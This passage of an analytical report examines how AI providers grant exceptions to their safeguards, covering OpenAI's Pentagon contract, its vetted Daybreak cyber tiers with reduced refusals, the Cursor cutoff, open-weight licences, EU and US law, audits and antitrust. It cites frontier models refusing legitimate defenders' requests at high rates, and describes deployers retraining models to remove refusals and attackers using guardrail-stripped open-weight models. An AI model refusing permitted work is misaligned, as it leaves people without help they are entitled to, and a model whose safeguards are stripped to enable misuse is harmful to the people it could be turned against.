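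But a classifier can't determine what the contract allows. A request to analyse someone's messages may look the same whether that person is a foreign spy or an American being monitored unlawfully, and only the Pentagon has the facts needed to tell which. The published passages also don't establish whether "all lawful purposes" or OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards takes priority if the classifier blocks a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. Cloud deployment prevents the model from running on a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran.

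The Pentagon also accepted from OpenAI a kind of technical control similar to the one it had feared from Anthropic. Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no such ability, while OpenAI openly says that it can update the safeguards on its deployed system. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or the redacted section may limit what OpenAI can change.

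OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the agreement. That would stop the misuse of OpenAI's own models, but the Pentagon now has several other suppliers, and what happened to Anthropic might deter OpenAI from terminating.

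## Commercial access terms, approved exceptions and vetted-customer tiers

An ordinary company that wants looser safeguards than the standard ones can't threaten a provider as the Pentagon did. It usually has to apply, and the provider decides. Cybersecurity firms have a strong reason to apply, because a defender and an attacker may send a model the same request. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models as AI companies tried to avoid helping hackers.

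OpenAI's programme for these firms, Daybreak, has published rules for two tiers of vetted customers, Blue and Red. OpenAI has a separate programme for partners that sell security products. The table compares Daybreak with the other exceptions that providers openly offer.

| Exception | What the provider relaxes | Who decides | What a competitor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions | Written restrictions, for one partner and one use | OpenAI | That OpenAI grants exceptions, and on what general grounds |
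| Anthropic's exceptions for government bodies | Written restrictions | Anthropic | The factors Anthropic weighs, and an example |
| Modified filters and monitoring on Azure | Filters, and the storage of prompts for human review | Microsoft | That customers can apply |
| Daybreak Blue and Red | Filters and trained refusals for security work | OpenAI | The rules of each tier, and some of the members |
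| Daybreak partner programme | The ban on building Daybreak into products for customers | OpenAI | Some of the members |

OpenAI requires all Daybreak members to follow its ordinary usage policies and a separate cyber abuse policy, which forbids breaking into systems without authorisation. It also warns that some safeguards may still block requests from Red customers.

### Two tiers of looser safeguards

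*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Blue tier removes the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's general models. The Red tier also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less often.

OpenAI compared the access tiers on requests for advanced help, such as getting past a login check or linking several software flaws into one attack. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, which switches the filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version for Red customers, completed 95.0%. The general model's training therefore caused nearly all of its refusals in this test. But OpenAI designed the test around requests that its general model tends to refuse, so the result doesn't show how much Blue helps with more routine work, such as analysing malicious code.

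Daybreak customers also accept tighter controls. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and makes them attest to how they will use the models. Individual members need a physical security key to sign in. For GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, customers must also connect from approved internet addresses. OpenAI added monitoring for rule-breaking and more frequent check-ins from the model when a request is risky, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A Red customer therefore gets fewer refusals but stricter vetting and monitoring. If the checks work, they reduce the damage from misuse that other deployers would otherwise share.

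Access also depends on the model. OpenAI delayed the release of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, after the model reached what the company considers critical hacking ability in safety tests. Customers of the public version and most Blue customers get the standard safeguards.

| Model | Standard customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
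| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

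OpenAI approves the organisation, but the organisation's administrators choose which employees or projects may use the looser setting, which is off by default. Amazon Bedrock customers can also get both tiers, through separately named versions of the GPT-5.6 models.

### How much the published rules reveal

Because the rules for these exceptions are published, the exceptions are less secret than terms in a confidential order form. A security firm that sees a competitor using Astra for work that the public version refuses can look up which approval the competitor probably has and apply for it too.

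Published criteria may also change what a customer believes about its rivals. If customer A knows that customer B meets the same criteria, it has good reason to expect that B will get the same approval, so it won't pay extra for an advantage over B. Public criteria that don't favour one applicant can therefore encourage the symmetric beliefs that make a provider's promise credible.

OpenAI also states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. This is close to a promise not to sell exceptions, but competitors can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it. OpenAI weighs each applicant's identity, risks and intended use, along with its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security company will probably do better on that last criterion than a small one, and a rejected applicant would struggle to show that OpenAI had applied it unfairly.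 Some individuals also have Red access "as an exception", although individuals can't apply for it, so OpenAI grants some exceptions outside its published system.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the bodies with access to its cyber models. These are mostly public bodies that don't compete for customers, so a private security firm would learn more from a list of its approved competitors. But thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and criminals might use a full list to choose whose accounts to attack. OpenAI could avoid that danger by showing the list to an outside auditor instead of publishing it.

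The ban on using Daybreak in products for customers limits the harm to competitors. A member can't resell its access or build the looser model into software it sells. But it may test systems it doesn't own with explicit permission, so a consultancy can apparently use Daybreak on its clients' systems. It could offer a better service than a consultancy that OpenAI had turned down.

The partner programme is closer to the licensing example because it lets a deployer use the exception in its own product. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives Cloudflare and Cisco as examples of companies that can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products. OpenAI's Daybreak eligibility page refers firms with such products to the partner programme but doesn't give the programme's terms. The published rules are therefore most detailed for internal use,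 where an exception is least likely to take customers from a rival.

OpenAI can also change the rules at any time. It stated in an earlier version of its eligibility page that only Red customers could have reduced refusals on Astra, and that it was working on extending them to Blue. It later extended them only to Blue users whose organisations also had Red approval. OpenAI has also made the default setting stricter for approved API customers. They used to get the loosest setting they were entitled to unless they asked for something else. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, they get standard refusals unless they ask for the looser setting.

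Blue approval has also become less valuable, although OpenAI has not withdrawn it from anyone. In August it reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI then counted among its frontier models. It now does not reduce them on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI may have good safety reasons, since newer models can do more damage. OpenAI could loosen the rules for everyone just as easily, though competitors would at least be able to see that change.

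### What a firm outside the tier loses

A security firm without Red approval gets more refusals and can't use some of the best models for its work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. An executive at the security company SpecterOps, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model had finished in under a day work that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks. OpenAI chose that quotation for its announcement, so it probably describes one of the better results.

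Firms that rarely make such requests lose less than the gap between 95.0% and 2.0% suggests. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test, in which models had to find and report flaws in a codebase. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol with Blue access also did best at building a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine within the standard limit of 300 turns. A firm with Blue access may therefore lose little on code review but a lot on penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

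Suppose, in the licensing example, that vetting prevents all misuse. A loose licence then no longer costs each deployer 12, but it still takes 25 from a rival with a strict one. If the provider approves A but not B, A earns 85 and B earns 35. If it approves both, each earns 60 again. Joint profit is 120 in every case, so the provider can't collect more by keeping B out. It also has no financial reason to process B's application quickly, even though B loses 25 a year while waiting.

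A provider that sells security services itself may have a reason to keep B out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two such OpenAI products, one that runs penetration tests on web applications and one that prepares patches. OpenAI therefore decides how well its models work for firms that compete with these products. If half of the 25 that B loses went to OpenAI's own service instead of to A, OpenAI would earn 12.50 from B's exclusion. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has rejected applicants for this reason, but an applicant can't rule it out while OpenAI both runs a competing service and judges applications.

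### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

A provider also affects competition when it ends a deployer's access. OpenAI's May 2025 contract let it suspend a customer for breaking the rules. In August 2026, OpenAI used a different power against Cursor, a popular AI coding tool that let users choose among models from several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding tool that could compete with tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and give it no new ones before then.

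OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and gave two reasons. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Both companies now belonged to SpaceX. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor itself of anything. Its custom contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, so it didn't have to prove a breach. OpenAI also said that the approaching release of Astra made it more accountable for how customers used its models.

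The cutoff would have done limited damage to Cursor. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to the editor or used the models through Azure or Bedrock, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its models in Cursor. A provider's threat to stop supply is weaker when a competitor is ready to replace it.

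OpenAI didn't carry out the threat. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, got access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement has stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

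### Rule-breaker or rival

The Cursor case is hard to classify because the purchase gave Cursor an owner, SpaceX, with both a record of breaches and a competing frontier model. If OpenAI was responding to the breaches, it should have treated a non-competitor with the same record the same way, and been willing to restore access once it had a good safeguard against further breaches. If it was acting against a rival, SpaceX's record would have made little difference.

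Several facts support OpenAI's explanation. It had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, so it was evidently willing to sell to a company whose product competed with Codex. Its complaint about distillation rested on Musk's own testimony. The new agreement covers the use of outputs, which xAI had abused. SpaceX was still a competitor in December, so rivalry can't have been a sufficient reason to refuse it.

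But OpenAI also stood to gain as a competitor. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued in September that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative. The cutoff was also an imperfect defence against distillation, because users with their own OpenAI accounts could still have brought the models' outputs into SpaceX's editor, although OpenAI's terms would have bound them.

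The reversal doesn't settle which motive mattered more. OpenAI may have obtained the protections it wanted, or it may have used the threat to get a better price. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed either, and the published descriptions of the new protections are too vague to show what would prevent another dispute.

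Obeying a provider's rules protects other deployers only if the provider cuts off rule-breakers and not rivals. Deployers that expect it to cut off rivals will be wary of building products on its models or of accepting an acquisition offer from one of its competitors. Truell said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". In the experiment by Allain and colleagues, independent buyers invested much less when a supplier that owned their competitor could sabotage them.

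A provider could reassure such deployers by specifying in their contracts which breaches will end their access, and by letting an outsider decide whether one has happened. The change-of-ownership clause left the decision to OpenAI. But a provider also needs some freedom to act before a breach, because suspending a customer after distillation doesn't undo it.

The case also affects how seriously deployers take OpenAI's threats. OpenAI let its deadline pass without cutting Cursor off, so another large customer may expect to negotiate its way out of a similar notice. If the new protections are strong, the threat achieved its purpose, but makers of competing coding tools can't tell because the agreement is private. OpenAI says it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to ensure they comply with its terms, so Grok Build's terms could be stricter or looser than a smaller competitor's.

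### Licences for downloadable weights

A provider that releases its model's weights can't suspend anyone's access, so it can only attach conditions to the licence. A *behavioural-use licence* lets people use and adapt a model but forbids certain uses. The licence for BLOOM, an open language model, forbids using it to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether someone will commit a crime, among other things.

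These licences spread quickly after 2022, mostly in a family called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In September 2022, 209 model repositories had a RAIL licence, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024, 41,700 did, or 24%. Only the Apache licence, which doesn't restrict how people use a model, was more common, at 38%. Another 3,566 repositories had the licence for Meta's Llama 2, which also restricts use.

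The count of 41,700 repositories overstates how much these licences governed use. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences. Image generators were the most common type of model with behavioural restrictions, which McDuff and colleagues link to the use of such a licence for Stable Diffusion, a popular image model. Many of the repositories may therefore be variants of a few well-known models.

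The restrictions also differed between licences. McDuff and colleagues argue that this could confuse users and weaken the licences, and call for standard clauses that developers can adapt to fields such as medicine. Standard clauses would also help competing deployers, because two firms building on different models under the same clause could more easily tell whether the other was breaking it.

The provider could still sell one firm private permission to ignore a clause of a public licence, but the firm already has the weights and can ignore the clause without asking, so it would pay only to avoid a penalty. A penalty of 100 for a breach deters a deployer that would gain 13 from looser terms, as in the licensing example, only if the chance of paying it is above 13%. That chance is probably much lower for a small firm that doesn't disclose which model it uses.

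A company with lawyers and a reputation has more to lose by breaking the licence, so it is more likely to obey it. It may then lose customers to a competitor that accepted the same terms but breaks them.

Downloadable weights also make restrictions on provider-hosted models less effective. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. A security firm that OpenAI turns down can use such a model too. As open-weight models become more capable, the firm loses less by staying outside Daybreak, and OpenAI's vetting does less to keep the same abilities from attackers.

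## Laws and audits as a support for the provider's promise

A provider and a deployer can agree to change any term of their licence, and they are the ones who gain from a secret exception, but they can't waive a duty that the provider owes to the state. In the licensing example, a legal penalty removes the temptation if its expected cost is more than the 13 that the two would gain together. If a regulator has a one-in-four chance of finding the exception, the penalty has to be more than 52.

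A legal duty can also withstand pressure that a provider's own policy can't. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause removes the provider's restrictions, but a statutory ban on a use would still apply. However, a law helps only with the safeguards it covers, and someone has to detect breaches.

### What a provider owes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose* models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model carries *systemic risk*. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce dangers such as threats to safety and fundamental rights, or loss of control over the model.

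The EU AI Act generally requires providers to keep technical information up to date for regulators and for the firms that build on their models, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. Under the Act's annexes, this information includes the model's acceptable-use policy. A deployer therefore learns the general rules, but not whether a competitor has an exemption from them.

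The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Act also lets firms that build on a model file a complaint about its provider. A deployer that suspects a secret exception can therefore ask the Commission to look at contracts the deployer can't see. But the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and favouring a competitor isn't a breach in itself. If a provider secretly let one tutoring app write students' essays, the other tutoring apps would lose customers, but the provider would probably still be meeting its duties under the Act.

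### A deployer that retrains away the safeguards

Suppose a model took 6 × 10^25 calculations to train and refuses to write malicious code. A deployer wants a version that doesn't refuse, and retraining the model takes 10^21 calculations. Responsibility for the retrained model depends on who retrains it and how much computing they use.

| Who retrains the model | Who has the model duties for the change | Who has the duties for the finished product |
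|---|---|---|
| The provider, or a contractor on its behalf | The provider | The deployer |
| The deployer, with up to a third of the original computing | Probably nobody | The deployer |
| The deployer, with more than a third | The deployer | The deployer |

If the provider does the retraining, the result is legally still the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission treats all of a provider's later training as part of one life cycle. The provider's duty to reduce systemic risk therefore also covers the looser version, and the provider can't pass that duty to the customer who asked for that version.

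A deployer that retrains a model itself becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls this the core test and describes the threshold, one-third of the computing used to train the original, as a rule of thumb. In the example the threshold is 2 × 10^25 calculations, and the deployer used one twenty-thousandth of that. If a deployer doesn't know how much computing the original took, the threshold for models with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The deployer in the example is far below that too.

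A deployer whose changes to a model with systemic risk exceeded the threshold would have to meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission. For changes above the threshold to other models, its duties would cover only the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider may still have duties.

The amount of computing is a poor measure of this kind of change. Teaching a model a new language probably takes much more training than teaching it to stop refusing, but removing refusals can be far more dangerous. The Commission could still argue that removing them changed the systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the assessment as case by case and says the Commission expects few current modifications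 to reach the threshold. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that firms become providers only if they exceed the threshold, so the deployer would have a good counterargument.

The deployer takes on the duties for the product it builds, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But the heaviest duties apply only in high-risk fields, and a deployer that builds a coding tool might have few.

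These rules give a provider a reason to let the deployer do the retraining. If the deployer uses the provider's own fine-tuning service, the Commission would have to decide which of them did the training. The threshold is also irrelevant to most other ways of loosening a licence. For example, Microsoft does no training when it turns off a filter for an Azure customer.

### Whether an auditor would see a secret exception

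An annual audit happens whether or not a suspicious competitor files a complaint. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require one, under SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor would have a good chance of finding an exception that weakened a safeguard against a catastrophic risk such as biological weapons. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. If the framework promised every customer the same safeguards, the auditor would need to see the order forms. But the auditor checks only whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, so a developer whose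 framework allows exceptions can make one and still pass. The audit also doesn't cover exceptions unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Competing deployers would learn much less than the auditor. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. Developers must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these reports list "generally applicable restrictions", so a deployer could read a rule without learning that the developer had waived it for someone else. A general loosening of the rules would become public, because the developer must publish any change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

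The penalties are small for companies of this size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so neither deployers nor victims can sue under it. A $1 million fine alone wouldn't deter an exception worth $5 million to the provider and its customer, even if the exception were certain to be discovered.

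An audit may strengthen the promise more through its effect on the provider's reputation. In the earlier example of repeated dealing, a provider with a 50% chance each year of losing its market kept its promise only if deployers had about a 66% chance of discovering a breach. An annual audit could raise the chance that high if the published report were detailed enough. For example, it could state how many customers have relaxed safeguards, and which safeguards, without naming the customers.

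The Illinois law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except those made in good faith. This gives some legal force to a clear promise to make no exceptions, but it also gives a cautious developer a reason to make a vaguer promise.

The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the auditing organisations. That would make it riskier for an auditor to overlook a client's exceptions.

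California's governor signed two AI audit laws in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. Neither seems to require a company to hire an auditor, and MLex (2026) called the laws a first step towards future audit requirements. A registered auditor would therefore see a secret exception only if the provider let it examine the relevant contracts. A provider that wanted to reassure its deployers could ask for such an audit, and the state's standards might make the result more believable.

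The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the country but is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model.

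The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's wording, under which an external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A filter that a provider deliberately switches off for one customer is arguably still operating as intended. An auditor who found the exception would report it to the provider's board, not to other deployers. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, so the accord doesn't cover exceptions they grant as resellers.

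Congress may change these arrangements. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state AI laws less strict than its own. The redraft would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

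### Liability for the harm

An audit may reveal an exception, but liability makes granting one less profitable by raising *u*, the provider's own cost of a loose licence. If each loose licence causes harm of 30 to outsiders, as before, the provider is no longer tempted to grant one once victims can recover more than about 43% of that harm from it.

The provider could require in the licence that the deployer cover any damages. If the deployer could pay them, the provider still wouldn't be tempted to grant the exception, because the deployer would offer less for it. But suppose the deployer is a start-up with only 5 in assets. If the law holds only the deployer liable, the two pay at most 5 in damages and still gain 8 overall. If the law holds the provider liable for the full 30, they lose 17 overall. Making the provider liable therefore matters most when its customers are small.

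Liability also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which exceptions are justified. If vetting reduces the expected harm from a security firm's exception to 4, the provider and the firm still gain 9, so the exception goes ahead. The provider may refuse some useful exceptions, however, because it has to pay for harm to outsiders but can't charge them for benefits.

The main objection to provider liability is that a provider can't control every deployment, especially if it sells through a cloud platform or releases its weights. Suppose misuse causes 20 of harm under a strict licence and 50 under a loose one. If the provider is liable for all harm, only the difference of 30 discourages it from loosening the licence. It would owe the other 20 even under the strict licence, so it might raise its prices, turn away small deployers or stop releasing weights.

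A rule based on fault answers much of this objection. The provider would pay nothing if it kept reasonable safeguards, and the full 50 if it relaxed them without good reason. To remove a gain of 13, victims would need to recover only 26% of the harm, compared with 43% when the provider is liable for all harm. But the court has to learn about the exception, so victims would need a right to see the licence. The court would also have to treat unreasonably weak monitoring as a fault, or the provider could avoid liability by monitoring less.

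The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, puts some of this into law. It treats software as a product and lets people who suffer injury or property damage from a defective product claim compensation without proving fault. They can claim from the product's manufacturer and from the maker of a defective component, and a licensed model probably counts as a component. Neither the manufacturer nor the component maker can use a contract to avoid this liability to victims. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. This rule has no computing threshold, so it could apply to the deployer that retrained the model to remove its refusals. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost to fraud.

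US law is less settled. In October a White House task force began considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC was also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A provider that sold exceptions while publicly denying it might face a deception claim, but such a claim would be harder to bring against a provider that openly reserved the right to make exceptions.

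On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors on judging companies' AI compliance programmes. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the guidance emphasises ongoing monitoring and independent testing, and covers firms that use AI as well as those that build it. A deployer that asked its provider to reduce monitoring might therefore have more to explain after an accident.

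### When common safeguards look like collusion

A provider and its deployers could try to agree on common safeguards in open talks. In the Düsseldorf experiment, open talks led to more restraint than private ones. But competition law restricts what rival deployers may agree on. In the US, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing between competitors outright, and weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements under the *rule of reason*.

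A provider faces fairly little legal risk if it decides alone to give every deployer the same strict licence and publishes it. The risk grows if it privately assures each deployer that the others have accepted the same limits, even though this is the assurance deployers want. Toys "R" Us made a similar arrangement when it persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, each on the understanding that its competitors would do the same. In 2000, a US appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another.

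Safety is a risky defence for an agreement among deployers not to compete by loosening safeguards. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe work. A contribution to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to argue that agencies shouldn't weigh safety benefits against lost competition. The deployers' argument would be similar to the engineers'. They would have a better case for a technical standard that made their products more attractive to customers, since that would also benefit competition.

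US agencies are more permissive about sharing technical information. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share details of cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the same reasoning will probably cover much sharing of model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but agreements on deployment conditions and technical standards carry more antitrust risk. Deployers could therefore warn each other about a new way to bypass a filter with less risk than they could discuss which filters each will keep.

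Firms have lacked broader guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies have asked for comments on a replacement, including on joint licensing and information sharing. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they had not issued one by July 2026. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and contributors to the Chamber's November survey were still asking for it.

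In the EU, an exchange of information can break competition law even without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes this rule when discussing pricing software, but it could also apply to a provider that passed confidential licence terms between rival deployers. Publishing the terms would be safer, as would having an auditor confirm only that every licence met the published standard.

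Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, a technical standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent, everyone has fair access to the result and nobody has to comply. The last condition makes it harder for a provider to make its promise credible, because a deployer could abandon a voluntary standard whenever that became profitable. The Commission can still allow a binding standard if the firms show that its benefits outweigh the loss of competition and that consumers get a fair share of those benefits.

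### The case for and against an exemption

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government in September 2026 for a narrow waiver that would let AI laboratories discuss safety and slower development. Six days later, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the claim relies largely on the chief executives' public replies to Amodei's essay.

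The best argument for an exemption, which the lawsuit illustrates, is that agencies can promise not to bring a case, but their guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the courts. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing protections, such as a statute on joint research, cover only part of the risk. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* argues that clear safe harbours would encourage companies to share information and reduce risks without waiting for the government.

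Opponents worry that large companies would use an antitrust exemption against smaller ones. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI said it didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Most contributors to the Chamber's survey also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

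The antitrust exemption under discussion in Congress would do little to support a provider's promise to its deployers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a proposal by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that covers information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. It wouldn't clearly protect talks about which safeguards each deployer must keep. A provider that wanted such talks could instead ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The letter wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit, but a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

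If a regulator sets the minimum safeguards, the firms don't have to agree on them. This also avoids a danger of a broad exemption, which could protect a provider and its deployers if they agreed to drop a costly safeguard that benefits only outsiders. The regulator still has to choose the minimum carefully. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum that binds only deployers can make products less safe.
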